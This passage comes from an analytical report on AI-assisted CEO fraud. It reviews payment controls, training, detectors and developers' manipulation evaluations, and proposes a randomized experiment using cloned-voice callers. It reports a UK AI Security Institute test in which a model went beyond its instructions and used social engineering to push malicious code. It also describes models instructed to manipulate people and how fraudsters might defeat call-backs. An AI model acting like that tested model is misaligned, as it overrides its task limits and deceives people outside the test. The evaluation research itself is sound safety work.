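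Changes in recording could explain part of the fall. In a separate dataset, the share of APP losses where banks could not establish how the fraud began rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025. If banks know less about how frauds start, they may also misclassify more of them. A move to foreign accounts is a less likely explanation, because UK Finance counts payments sent abroad from British accounts.

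Payment controls probably explain some of the fall in CEO fraud, but these data can't separate their effect from changes in how fraud is recorded and which scams criminals choose. The data also can't show whether controls stopped any fraud attempts that used cloned voices.

### Training employees to recognise fraud

Training aims to make employees less likely to comply with fraudulent requests, so that fewer reach the payment controls. Many companies show a training page to anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking.

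Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it months earlier.

One reason is that few people used the training. A typical simulated email fooled about 10% of recipients, so most employees saw no training page that month. Of those who saw one, over half left within ten seconds and fewer than a quarter finished. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

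Other large studies are mostly discouraging:

- *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 company employees for 15 months. In the group offered voluntary training after a click, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it.
- *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found a slight benefit from training. But emails that merely warned of consequences worked equally well, according to Ho and colleagues.
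- Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulations involving 19,341 university employees. Clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that encouraged employees to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more favourable results. Over a year of continuous training, unsafe responses fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the fall may reflect changes in how difficult the emails were as well as learning, and the paper acknowledges that its design didn't fully remove such influences.

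All these studies used email and measured clicks or similar mistakes, so they don't show whether training would help an accountant who hears the chief executive's voice on the phone. Employees who received Bullée's leaflet, which included an instruction to verify requests, did comply less with human callers, at least briefly. Training employees to check requests may therefore be more useful than training them to recognize cloned voices, which did little to improve listeners' accuracy in laboratory tests.

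### Software that judges the voice

Deepfake detectors look for signs that software generated a voice or image. To be useful to a company, a detector must work on compressed telephone audio, work on cloning tools its developers have never seen, and raise few false alarms. If one call in 10,000 is a clone, and a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, the company would investigate about 100 genuine calls for every clone it caught. Even a perfect detector would miss a human mimic or a typed message, both of which a call-back would expose.

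Some banks already use a related technology, voice biometrics, to check whether a caller sounds like the account holder. A good enough clone could defeat it. Yet British losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest total on record, and UK Finance partly credits this software. The fall suggests that cloned voices were not routinely defeating banks' telephone checks, but the evidence is weak because fewer customers now bank by telephone and the figures don't show how many of the calls the software screened used cloned voices.

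### Could AI defeat the controls too?

A criminal could clone a second approver's voice as easily as the chief executive's. The fake colleagues in the Arup meeting served much the same purpose as a cloned approver, so approval from another person on the same call shouldn't count as an independent check.

Defeating a call-back is harder, because the criminal would need to control the executive's telephone line or persuade the employee to call a different number. A clone helps with the conversation only after the criminal has done one of these. Published accounts of the main AI impersonation cases don't describe a clone answering a call to a number the company already had. In the alleged American scheme, the criminals instead referred employees to a fake lawyer.

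AI could also help criminals pass the name check. If they can use deepfakes to open an account in a name that suits their story, as BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn, the payer will see a match. But in 2020 criminals were already using accounts with matching names, and talking victims past the warnings when the names didn't match. A language model that can hold a convincing conversation might talk victims past warnings more cheaply, so blocking a suspicious payment gives a bank more protection than showing a warning the employee can dismiss.

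## What do current manipulation evaluations compare AI with?

Before releasing their most powerful models, AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm if misused. Some of these evaluations cover manipulation. Google DeepMind compares its chatbots with information cards, the UK's AI Security Institute compares AI with skilled human persuaders, and other tests compare one AI model with another.

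### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). The paper defines manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias.

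Participants began by giving their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of these conditions:

- **Cards:** Participants read information cards that favoured one side, without using AI.
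- **Covert goal:** Participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent facts.
- **Manipulative tactics:** The model had the same kind of goal, and its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money. In the American version, they could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment strategy, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

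### Large effects on belief, smaller effects on money

The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. A view was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least halfway to full agreement. It was "reversed" if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Manipulative tactics |
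|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

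Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 99 people who read the cards strengthened their view and 489 didn't, which gives odds of about 0.20. With the manipulative model, 316 did and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of 4.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

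The share of people who changed their view rose from 17% to 49%. That is about 2.9 times as many people, not almost five times as many, as a reader might assume from the odds ratio of 4.76. The share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 62%, an uplift ratio of 1.2, while the odds ratio was 1.52, with an interval from 1.28 to 1.81.

Finance was also the only subject in which the AI clearly affected what people did with money. The increases in policy donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

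Even the finance result is weak evidence of whether people would comply with a fraudulent payment request. The study offered the $1 bet after the chat, and participants staked it on a strategy they had chosen themselves. The outcome may therefore reflect their confidence in that strategy. In CEO fraud, the impostor asks for the money, and the employee expects no profit from sending it.

### How the cards affect the result

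The odds ratio for strengthened views was highest in finance partly because the cards strengthened fewer people's views there. In finance, the manipulative model strengthened the views of 49% of people, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. The cards strengthened the views of only 17% in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. The three topics used different scales, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much a weak baseline can raise an odds ratio.

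Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. The health cards looked like focus group reviews, which participants may have found more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

Cards also can't answer questions. The researchers suggest that chatting with the model may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. A human adviser could have done the same. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of conversation.

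Outcomes in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that findings about manipulation in one region may not hold in another. However, these comparisons pooled people who used the AI with people who read the cards. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not whether the AI's uplift was larger or smaller there.

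### More manipulation without more success

The study separates efficacy (how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour) from propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics). To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model check the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The tested model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal.

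It therefore manipulated more than three times as often but persuaded about as many people. In the policy experiments, no difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant.

Elsewhere, instructions to manipulate raised the share of strengthened views in finance from 42% to 49%, and the share of reversed views in health from 41% to 55%. But the researchers didn't count tactics in those chats, so they can't say whether the model succeeded because it manipulated more. The covert-goal model also had instructions not to deceive, so honesty may explain part of the difference.

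People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The counts are also approximate, because the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

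For fraud, efficacy matters more than propensity (how often a model deceives unprompted), because a criminal would tell the model to deceive. The important questions are whether the model agrees to help and whether the victim then pays.

### How the results affect a release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) explains how the company uses such results. It defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google reduces that risk. A model reaches the harmful manipulation CCL if, when interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably lead to additional severe harm. Google calls this CCL exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

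A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Read literally, that baseline includes human con artists. The information cards are a much weaker comparison, so a model could far outperform them and still add little to what a practised telephone fraudster can already do.

Google also sets an alert threshold, which *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes as slightly below the CCL. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the CCL before the next planned assessment, so it gets a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes new safeguards. Google may instead adjust the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

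If a model reaches the CCL itself, Google requires a safety case before most external releases. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends stronger protection against model theft, but not the strictest level, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has other defenses. When judging the remaining risk, Google may consider what other public models can do and how often related harm has occurred. Fraud statistics could therefore be relevant to a release, although the framework's description of harmful manipulation doesn't mention fraud.

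### What Google found in successive Gemini models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than information cards did on most measures, but was not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective. The results weren't near the alert threshold, and Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical capability level (CCL).

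The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows whether manipulation is getting worse from one model to the next, but not how either model compares with a person. If about 420 people chatted with each model, as the report's figures suggest, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the models only if it was about ten percentage points or more.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. At that ratio, the model would change 42% of people's minds if the cards changed 17%, as in the finance experiments, or 78% if the cards changed 50%. Google again found that the model was below the alert threshold and hadn't reached the CCL.

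Neither document gives the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came. The maximum also depends on the subjects tested, since Gemini 3 Pro had an odds ratio of 4.76 in the larger study's finance experiments. A threshold set for political opinions could be too low or too high for investments. A threshold for either subject wouldn't show how many employees would obey a fake executive.

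Google has continued to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on the subject, including an assessment against the CCL and a section on testing by outside organisations.

### Comparisons with skilled people

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a much stronger baseline. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Their four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

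According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the AI still moved people's views about five points further than the debaters and canvassers did. In the final experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The donation experiment is closer to payment fraud than DeepMind's finance task is, because people gave away real money and the AI was compared with professional canvassers. But the money went to a well-known charity, and the canvassers weren't pretending to be someone the donor knew. Donors were also under a different kind of pressure from an employee who receives what looks like an order from the chief executive.

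Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The AI's advantage would probably shrink on a telephone call, where nobody can take in several paragraphs at once. A fraudster posing as a CEO may also prefer to say very little, since each detail gives the employee something to check.

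Anthropic used a weaker human baseline in its 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It compared short arguments by its Claude models with arguments by ordinary people and measured how much each argument changed readers' agreement with a claim. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, were about as persuasive as the human ones. The study tested single written messages and did not measure whether readers acted differently.

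OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a test of political persuasion that compared AI and human voices, with more than 3,800 American participants. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and AI voice conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. GPT-4o used its own voice instead of copying someone the listeners knew, and current models may do better. The test still shows that researchers can compare AI with people by voice as well as in writing.

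Other political experiments have used different baselines. In one that Tadepalli describes, AI talked to voters before elections in the US, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. A campaign could realistically use advertisements instead of AI, but an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections.

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also warns that turning this ability into real influence may be hard. These arguments are a good reason not to predict fraud losses from opinion studies, but politics and fraud have different requirements. Influencing an election requires changing many voters' minds for long enough to affect their votes, while an impostor may need to convince only one accountant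 for an afternoon.

Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that wins an honest debate about taxes may still be unable to maintain a false identity when its target asks an unexpected question.

### Comparisons between AI systems

Some experiments compare AI with AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage.

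Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These results suggest that safeguards can reduce a model's ability to mislead, although a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The results don't show whether a human liar would have done better than the AI.

Other tests replace the human target with a second AI model. OpenAI's MakeMePay, an automated test that the company used in 2024 and 2025, comes closest to payment fraud. One model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model, which has an imaginary sum to spend. The test measures how often the second model pays and how much it gives away. It includes a direct request for money, but the target has no job, colleagues or payment rules. The baseline is usually another AI model's score.

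For CyberSecEval 3, its 2024 set of security tests, Meta had its Llama 3 model attempt spear phishing in a chat with another model that simulated the target. An AI judge scored the attempts, and Meta compared the scores with those of rival models. This comparison can show whether one model is better at plausible deception than another, but not whether either would get more money than a person would.

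The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures only whether a model tries to persuade, so it needs no human baseline. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models agreed to argue for harmful positions, from conspiracy theories to terrorism. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved while Google's had got worse. The eval helps show which models a criminal could easily misuse, but not how many victims would believe them.

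Akbulut and colleagues review several other automated tests and conclude that none can replace human participants, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Their own data show that simulations can overstate how often a model uses manipulative tactics. When told to manipulate, Gemini used such tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated people and 30.3% of replies to real participants. When it had only a covert goal, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to real and simulated people behaving differently in conversation.

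Simulation let the researchers give the model more hostile instructions than would have been ethically acceptable with real participants, and generate far more conversations. Simulations are useful for finding out what a model will say, but not for estimating a compliance rate.

### Which risks developers choose to track

A test result can affect a release only if the developer has decided to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. To stay in the framework, a risk had to meet several criteria, including that it was severe and that it was new compared with what existing tools made possible.

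That last criterion resembles marginal risk. Ordinary CEO fraud probably wouldn't meet it, since human impostors already commit the crime, but a large increase in scale or a sharp fall in cost might. A company needs a baseline for existing fraud to tell these cases apart.

Meta addressed fraud more directly. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale, "long form" fraud and scams among the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. It put them under cybersecurity, not manipulation. Economic damage is a better measure of executive fraud than changed opinions, because the harm is lost money. But the damage had to be widespread, so a tool that helped a gang defraud a few companies might not meet the threshold.

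The EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. This risk includes influence on large populations and on "high-stakes decision-makers", which could include a finance director. The Code lets developers choose among several kinds of evaluation, so a company could follow it without testing impersonation.

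The EU's AI Act also focuses on results more than tactics. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. DeepMind counts smaller effects too, partly because its researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. They also argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, and that developers can observe a model's behaviour before release but not the eventual harm.

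### Voice, impersonation and requests for money

| Test | Task | Outcome | Baseline | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Change views on policies, funds and supplements | Beliefs, commitments and small sums | Information cards | Text |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Change an opinion | Beliefs, petitions and donations | Cards and an earlier model | Text |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Win arguments and raise money | Opinions and real donations | Ordinary and expert persuaders | Text |
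| Anthropic, 2024 | Write a short argument | Agreement | Human-written arguments | Text |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Change political opinions | Opinions | Human clips and conversations | Voice |
| Costello and colleagues | Argue for or against a conspiracy theory | Beliefs and mock social media posts | AI arguing the other side | Text |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay | Get money from another model | Simulated payments | Other AI models | Text |
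| Meta, CyberSecEval 3 | Deceive a simulated target | AI judge's score | Other AI models | Text |
| FAR.AI | Argue for harmful positions | Whether the model tries | Other AI models | Text |

Only OpenAI's GPT-4o test used voice, and it measured political opinions. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist asking for payment, but its target was not human. Hackenburg's donation experiment involved real people and real money, but the cause was honest. No model in these tests imitated a particular person whom the human target knew.

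Part of the reason is what developers set out to measure. Akbulut and colleagues studied a model that manipulates the person chatting with it, and excluded the use of AI to produce deceptive material for someone else's campaign. They left audio and video for later work. In executive fraud, a criminal may use one AI tool to clone a voice and another to write the script, while the victim never knowingly interacts with a chatbot. Testing Gemini as a conversational partner covers only part of this process.

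Google chose its test topics by asking its own experts which severe harms from manipulation seemed most plausible. Outside testers then used about 75,000 prompts to test Gemini 3 Pro, focusing on radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. These concerns are reasonable, but a model could do well on such tests and still be useful to someone posing as a finance director.

Research ethics only partly explains these study designs. It rules out taking an employee's money, which is why DeepMind used invented funds and small bonuses. But Bullée's callers and the German phishing researchers deceived real employees without causing a serious loss.

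The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in its own testing in which a model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity task. The model used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Realistic tests are needed because a score for changing political opinions would be a poor guide to how often that kind of request succeeds.

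## How should a manipulation evaluation be measured against existing fraud?

A useful evaluation would send the same fraudulent request to comparable employees, using AI for some and criminals' existing methods for others, then count the payments from each group. Most of the design comes from two published frameworks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes how to determine what AI adds to an existing harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe how to measure that addition experimentally.

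### The marginal risk framework applied to executive fraud

The framework's six steps were designed for AI models that anyone can download, but they suit voice cloning and hosted chatbots equally well.

| Step | For executive fraud |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A gang poses as a chief executive to an employee who can order payments; the analyst states its skill, budget and tools |
| Existing risk | What human impostors already steal, and how often they succeed |
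| Existing defences | Filters, call-backs, second approvers and name matching, including how often staff skip them |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Extra payments that clear when the gang has AI and the defences are working |
| Ease of defending | Whether a cheap change, such as a call-back for every new payee, would cancel the gain |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How many gangs use AI, and how closely the employees tested resemble real targets |

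Most research skips the fourth step. The paper rated seven earlier analyses of AI misuse and found six incomplete. One was Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 discussion of voice-cloning scams, which clearly stated the threat and its assumptions but made little direct comparison with other technologies that could enable the same scams.

The analyst also has to choose a baseline, and the paper allows more than one. Comparing AI with human impostors shows what AI adds to fraud, while comparing a new model with publicly available ones shows what that release adds. Suppose a model achieves twice the compliance rate of human callers but only the same rate as three rival models that criminals can already use. Its uplift is two against the human baseline and one against the AI baseline. If the developer reported only the second figure, the model would appear to add nothing to fraud.

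### The proposed experiment

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Eight involved chemical, biological or similar weapons, one involved hacking, and none involved fraud. The largest reported sample was 100 people.

Those studies measure how well a would-be attacker performs. In fraud, success also depends on the target, so an experiment has to assign employees at random to different callers. Each employee would receive one request, in the chief executive's name, for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The story, the amount and the facts known about the company would be the same for everyone. The five groups would differ in who or what makes the request:

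- **Email:** a person writes the message and answers any replies.
- **Unskilled human:** someone with a few hours' practice telephones the employee.
- **Skilled human:** the caller is a professional who tests companies' defences by telephone.
- **AI with a stock voice:** an automated caller uses a voice the employee has never heard.
- **AI with a cloned voice:** the same automated caller uses the chief executive's voice.

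Within each group, researchers would randomly assign half the employees to work under the company's normal payment controls. The other half could release the payment alone, through a test version of the payment system. Researchers would intercept every payment before it left the company. Random assignment matters because an employee who knows that a colleague will check the payment may be less careful.

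| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Unskilled human and email | The effect of a telephone call |
| Skilled and unskilled human | The value of practice |
| AI with a stock voice and unskilled human | What AI adds for a beginner |
| AI with a stock voice and skilled human | Whether automation can replace a professional |
| AI with a cloned voice and AI with a stock voice | The effect of the executive's voice |
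| AI with a cloned voice and skilled human | What AI adds to the best existing method |
| Any of these differences with controls on and off | How much of the gain survives the company's defences |

A sixth group could hear a skilled human speaking through a cloned voice. Vaccaro and colleagues judge such combinations by dividing the performance of the human and AI together by that of the better of the two alone, so a result above one means the combination beats both. If the skilled human did much better than the automated caller using the same cloned voice, gangs would still need skilled callers, which would limit how many attempts they could make.

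Each human group needs many callers, perhaps 20, because a single caller's results would depend on that person's talent. The German phishing experiment had this weakness, since one expert wrote all the hand-tailored emails. The employees should include some who speak to the chief executive every week and some who never do, with random assignment within each category.

Giving every caller the same story makes the comparison fair but may hide some of what each caller does well. A skilled fraudster changes the story when an employee hesitates, and an AI caller can draw on far more background material. Researchers could use the fixed story to measure the effect of the voice, then run a second version, closer to what a company would face, in which callers choose their own approach within agreed limits.

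The researchers should record whether each employee submits the payment, calls the real executive, tells a colleague or reports the request. A clone that leaves compliance unchanged could still cause losses if it makes employees less likely to check. The researchers should also record the time and money spent on each attempt, to help judge whether AI would make more attempts worthwhile.

### Consent, deception and harmless substitutes for payment

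Participants in Google's manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro agreed in advance to take part, and an ethics committee that included outside academics approved the study. An employee can't give equally specific consent to a fake payment request, because knowing about the request beforehand would spoil the test.

General consent is more practical. The company could tell staff that it will test its payment procedures by email and telephone over the coming year, and let anyone opt out without giving a reason. The chief executive would have to agree to the cloning, and the researchers would delete the clone afterwards. They would also have to follow local law on recording calls.

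This arrangement would probably understate the compliance rate, because some employees would be expecting a test. It would distort the comparison between callers less, since every group would receive the same notice. But employees expecting a test might listen harder for a synthetic voice, which would lower compliance more in the AI groups. Researchers could check for this by varying how far in advance of the call employees receive the notice.

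An employee who believes they have just sent a large sum to a criminal may be badly frightened. Most of the employees Gilbert Chikli deceived lost their jobs, according to his prosecutor, so the fear is reasonable. A researcher should explain the test as soon as the employee submits the payment or ends the contact, and the company should never learn who complied. Because employees warn each other once they know about the test, the researchers would need to finish at each site within a day or so, or test only a few people there.

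Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who use a safe substitute, or proxy, for a harmful task to show that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the real task. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. This standard is weak, since a proxy that just met it would explain only about 6% of the variation in the real outcome. A proxy such as clicking a link or revealing an invented password might meet it and still predict fraudulent payments poorly.

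Fraud researchers, unlike those who study biological weapons, can let an employee do everything a real victim would do and stop only the money. An intercepted payment order is therefore the best substitute for a completed fraud. Adding the fake supplier to the company's list of payees is a weaker substitute, and asking employees what they would do is weaker still.

Publishing the full scripts could help criminals. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep study plans in a restricted registry, where independent reviewers can examine them before data collection begins. The public report could then give the design and results without the wording of the calls.

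### How many employees the experiment needs

The sample size depends on the two compliance rates that the experiment has to tell apart. If p₁ is the rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 683. A slightly more exact version gives about 685.

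Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than investigating a safe one.

| Rise in compliance | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 390 | 640 |
| 10% to 15% | 685 | 1,135 |
| 2% to 10% | 140 | 225 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 1,890 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 6,300 |

Even if only 2% of employees would make a large payment to an ordinary impostor, a fivefold increase, to 10%, is easy to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 27 times as many participants, although that rise would increase successful fraud by half. Nobody knows the actual baseline, so researchers should run a pilot before fixing the sample size.

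Splitting each of the five groups between controls on and off makes ten cells. The experiment needs 6,850 employees at 685 per cell, or 38,000 at 3,800 per cell. In the larger version, humans would make 15,200 calls, which at 15 minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work. Few companies have more than a handful of employees who can order large transfers, so hundreds or thousands of companies would have to take part.

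Colleagues also tend to behave alike because they share training and procedures. If researchers assign whole companies to a group, ten employees from one company provide less information than ten from different companies. With ten employees per company and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' behavior, the sample has to be 45% larger than if employees behaved independently. Assigning individuals within a company largely avoids this increase but makes it easier for a warning to spread between groups.

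Measuring payments that get past the controls is harder still. If 2% of employees comply with an ordinary impostor and 4% with a clone, and staff call back on 95% of orders, the rates fall to 0.1% and 0.2%. Detecting that difference would take about 23,500 people per group. Evaluators could use fewer people by estimating the compliance rate and the rate at which checks fail separately, then multiplying them. To estimate the second rate, cooperating employees could submit suspicious orders and record how often colleagues or the bank stop them. But this would miss cases in which a convincing voice persuades an employee to skip the check, so the main experiment still has to record who calls back.

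A small study that finds no significant difference doesn't show that AI is safe. Suppose 10% of 685 employees pay a skilled human and 13% of another 685 pay the AI. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI doing 0.4 percentage points worse than the human to 6.4 points better. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test to determine whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Showing that a clone adds less than one percentage point to a 2% baseline would take about 3,400 people per group, assuming the true effect is zero.

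Developers release models too often to repeat such a study each time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past experiments to predict a model's uplift from its results on cheaper automated tests, and running a new human study when the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. Nobody could make this prediction for fraud yet, because it requires results from several models tested on real employees.

### Turning uplift into losses

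An experiment measures how AI affects an attempt, but estimating its effect on national losses also requires knowing the share of attempts that use AI. Suppose criminals use AI in 10% of attempts, and it doubles the expected loss from each of those. If total losses without AI are 1, the new total is 0.9 + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1, an increase of 10%. If losses without AI were $3.047 billion, the FBI's 2025 figure for business email compromise (BEC), the increase would be about $305 million.

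A more general version separates the number of attempts from their success:

**change in total loss = a × (k × c − 1)**

Here a is the share of attempts made by gangs that adopt AI, counted before they adopt it. After adoption, those gangs make k times as many attempts, and each attempt is c times as likely to get the employee to comply. The other factors in the loss chain stay the same.

| Gangs that adopt AI (a) | Attempts (k) | Compliance (c) | Change in total loss | On $3.047 billion |
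|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same | Doubled | +10% | +$305 million |
| 10% | Doubled | Same | +10% | +$305 million |
| 10% | Doubled | Doubled | +30% | +$914 million |
| 10% | Doubled | Halved | None | None |
| 50% | Same | Up by a fifth | +10% | +$305 million |

The proposed experiment would estimate c but can't estimate k, which depends on whether gangs have enough targets, staff and bank accounts to use the extra capacity. Evidence on k has to come from seized criminal accounts, email filters and interviews with people who have worked in fraud. An evaluation that reports only a compliance rate leaves out k, which may be the more important half of the calculation.

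The $305 million estimate adds 10% to the FBI total as if none of those losses involved AI, although criminals were already using AI in 2025. If the $3.047 billion total already includes the 10% increase, AI caused about $277 million of the losses. Attempts that involved AI would account for twice that, about $554 million, because half of that money would have been lost without AI.

BEC also includes fake supplier invoices and fraud against home buyers, so this estimate covers more than fake executives. UK Finance recorded £5.6 million for CEO fraud in 2025, and the same 10% of that is only £560,000.

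Both inputs are so uncertain that a single figure would mislead. If gangs using AI make between 2% and 30% of attempts, and AI multiplies the expected loss from those attempts by between 0.8 and 3, American losses could fall by up to $183 million or rise by up to $1.8 billion. Losses could fall because a poor clone could make employees more suspicious.

### Costing a fraud phase by phase

Google DeepMind estimates the risk from AI-assisted hacking by calculating how much cheaper AI could make an attack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. According to Google, one or two experts reviewed each attack and estimated the cost of each of its seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The team also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

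The method draws on *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which defines a bottleneck as a phase that is especially hard for the attacker. AI makes the most difference if it removes a bottleneck. Google then tests its models on related skills. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on individual skills but none of 13 newer challenges that simulated a whole attack. The model passed the alert threshold for hacking, but Google judged that it did not reach the critical capability level (CCL).

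The same method could work for fraud, since court records describe cases such as Pathé and the Le Drian impersonation in detail. The costs below are invented.

| Phase | Cost without AI | Share AI could automate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the company | €2,000 | 90% | €1,800 |
| Contact and persuade the employee | €3,000 | 50% | €1,500 |
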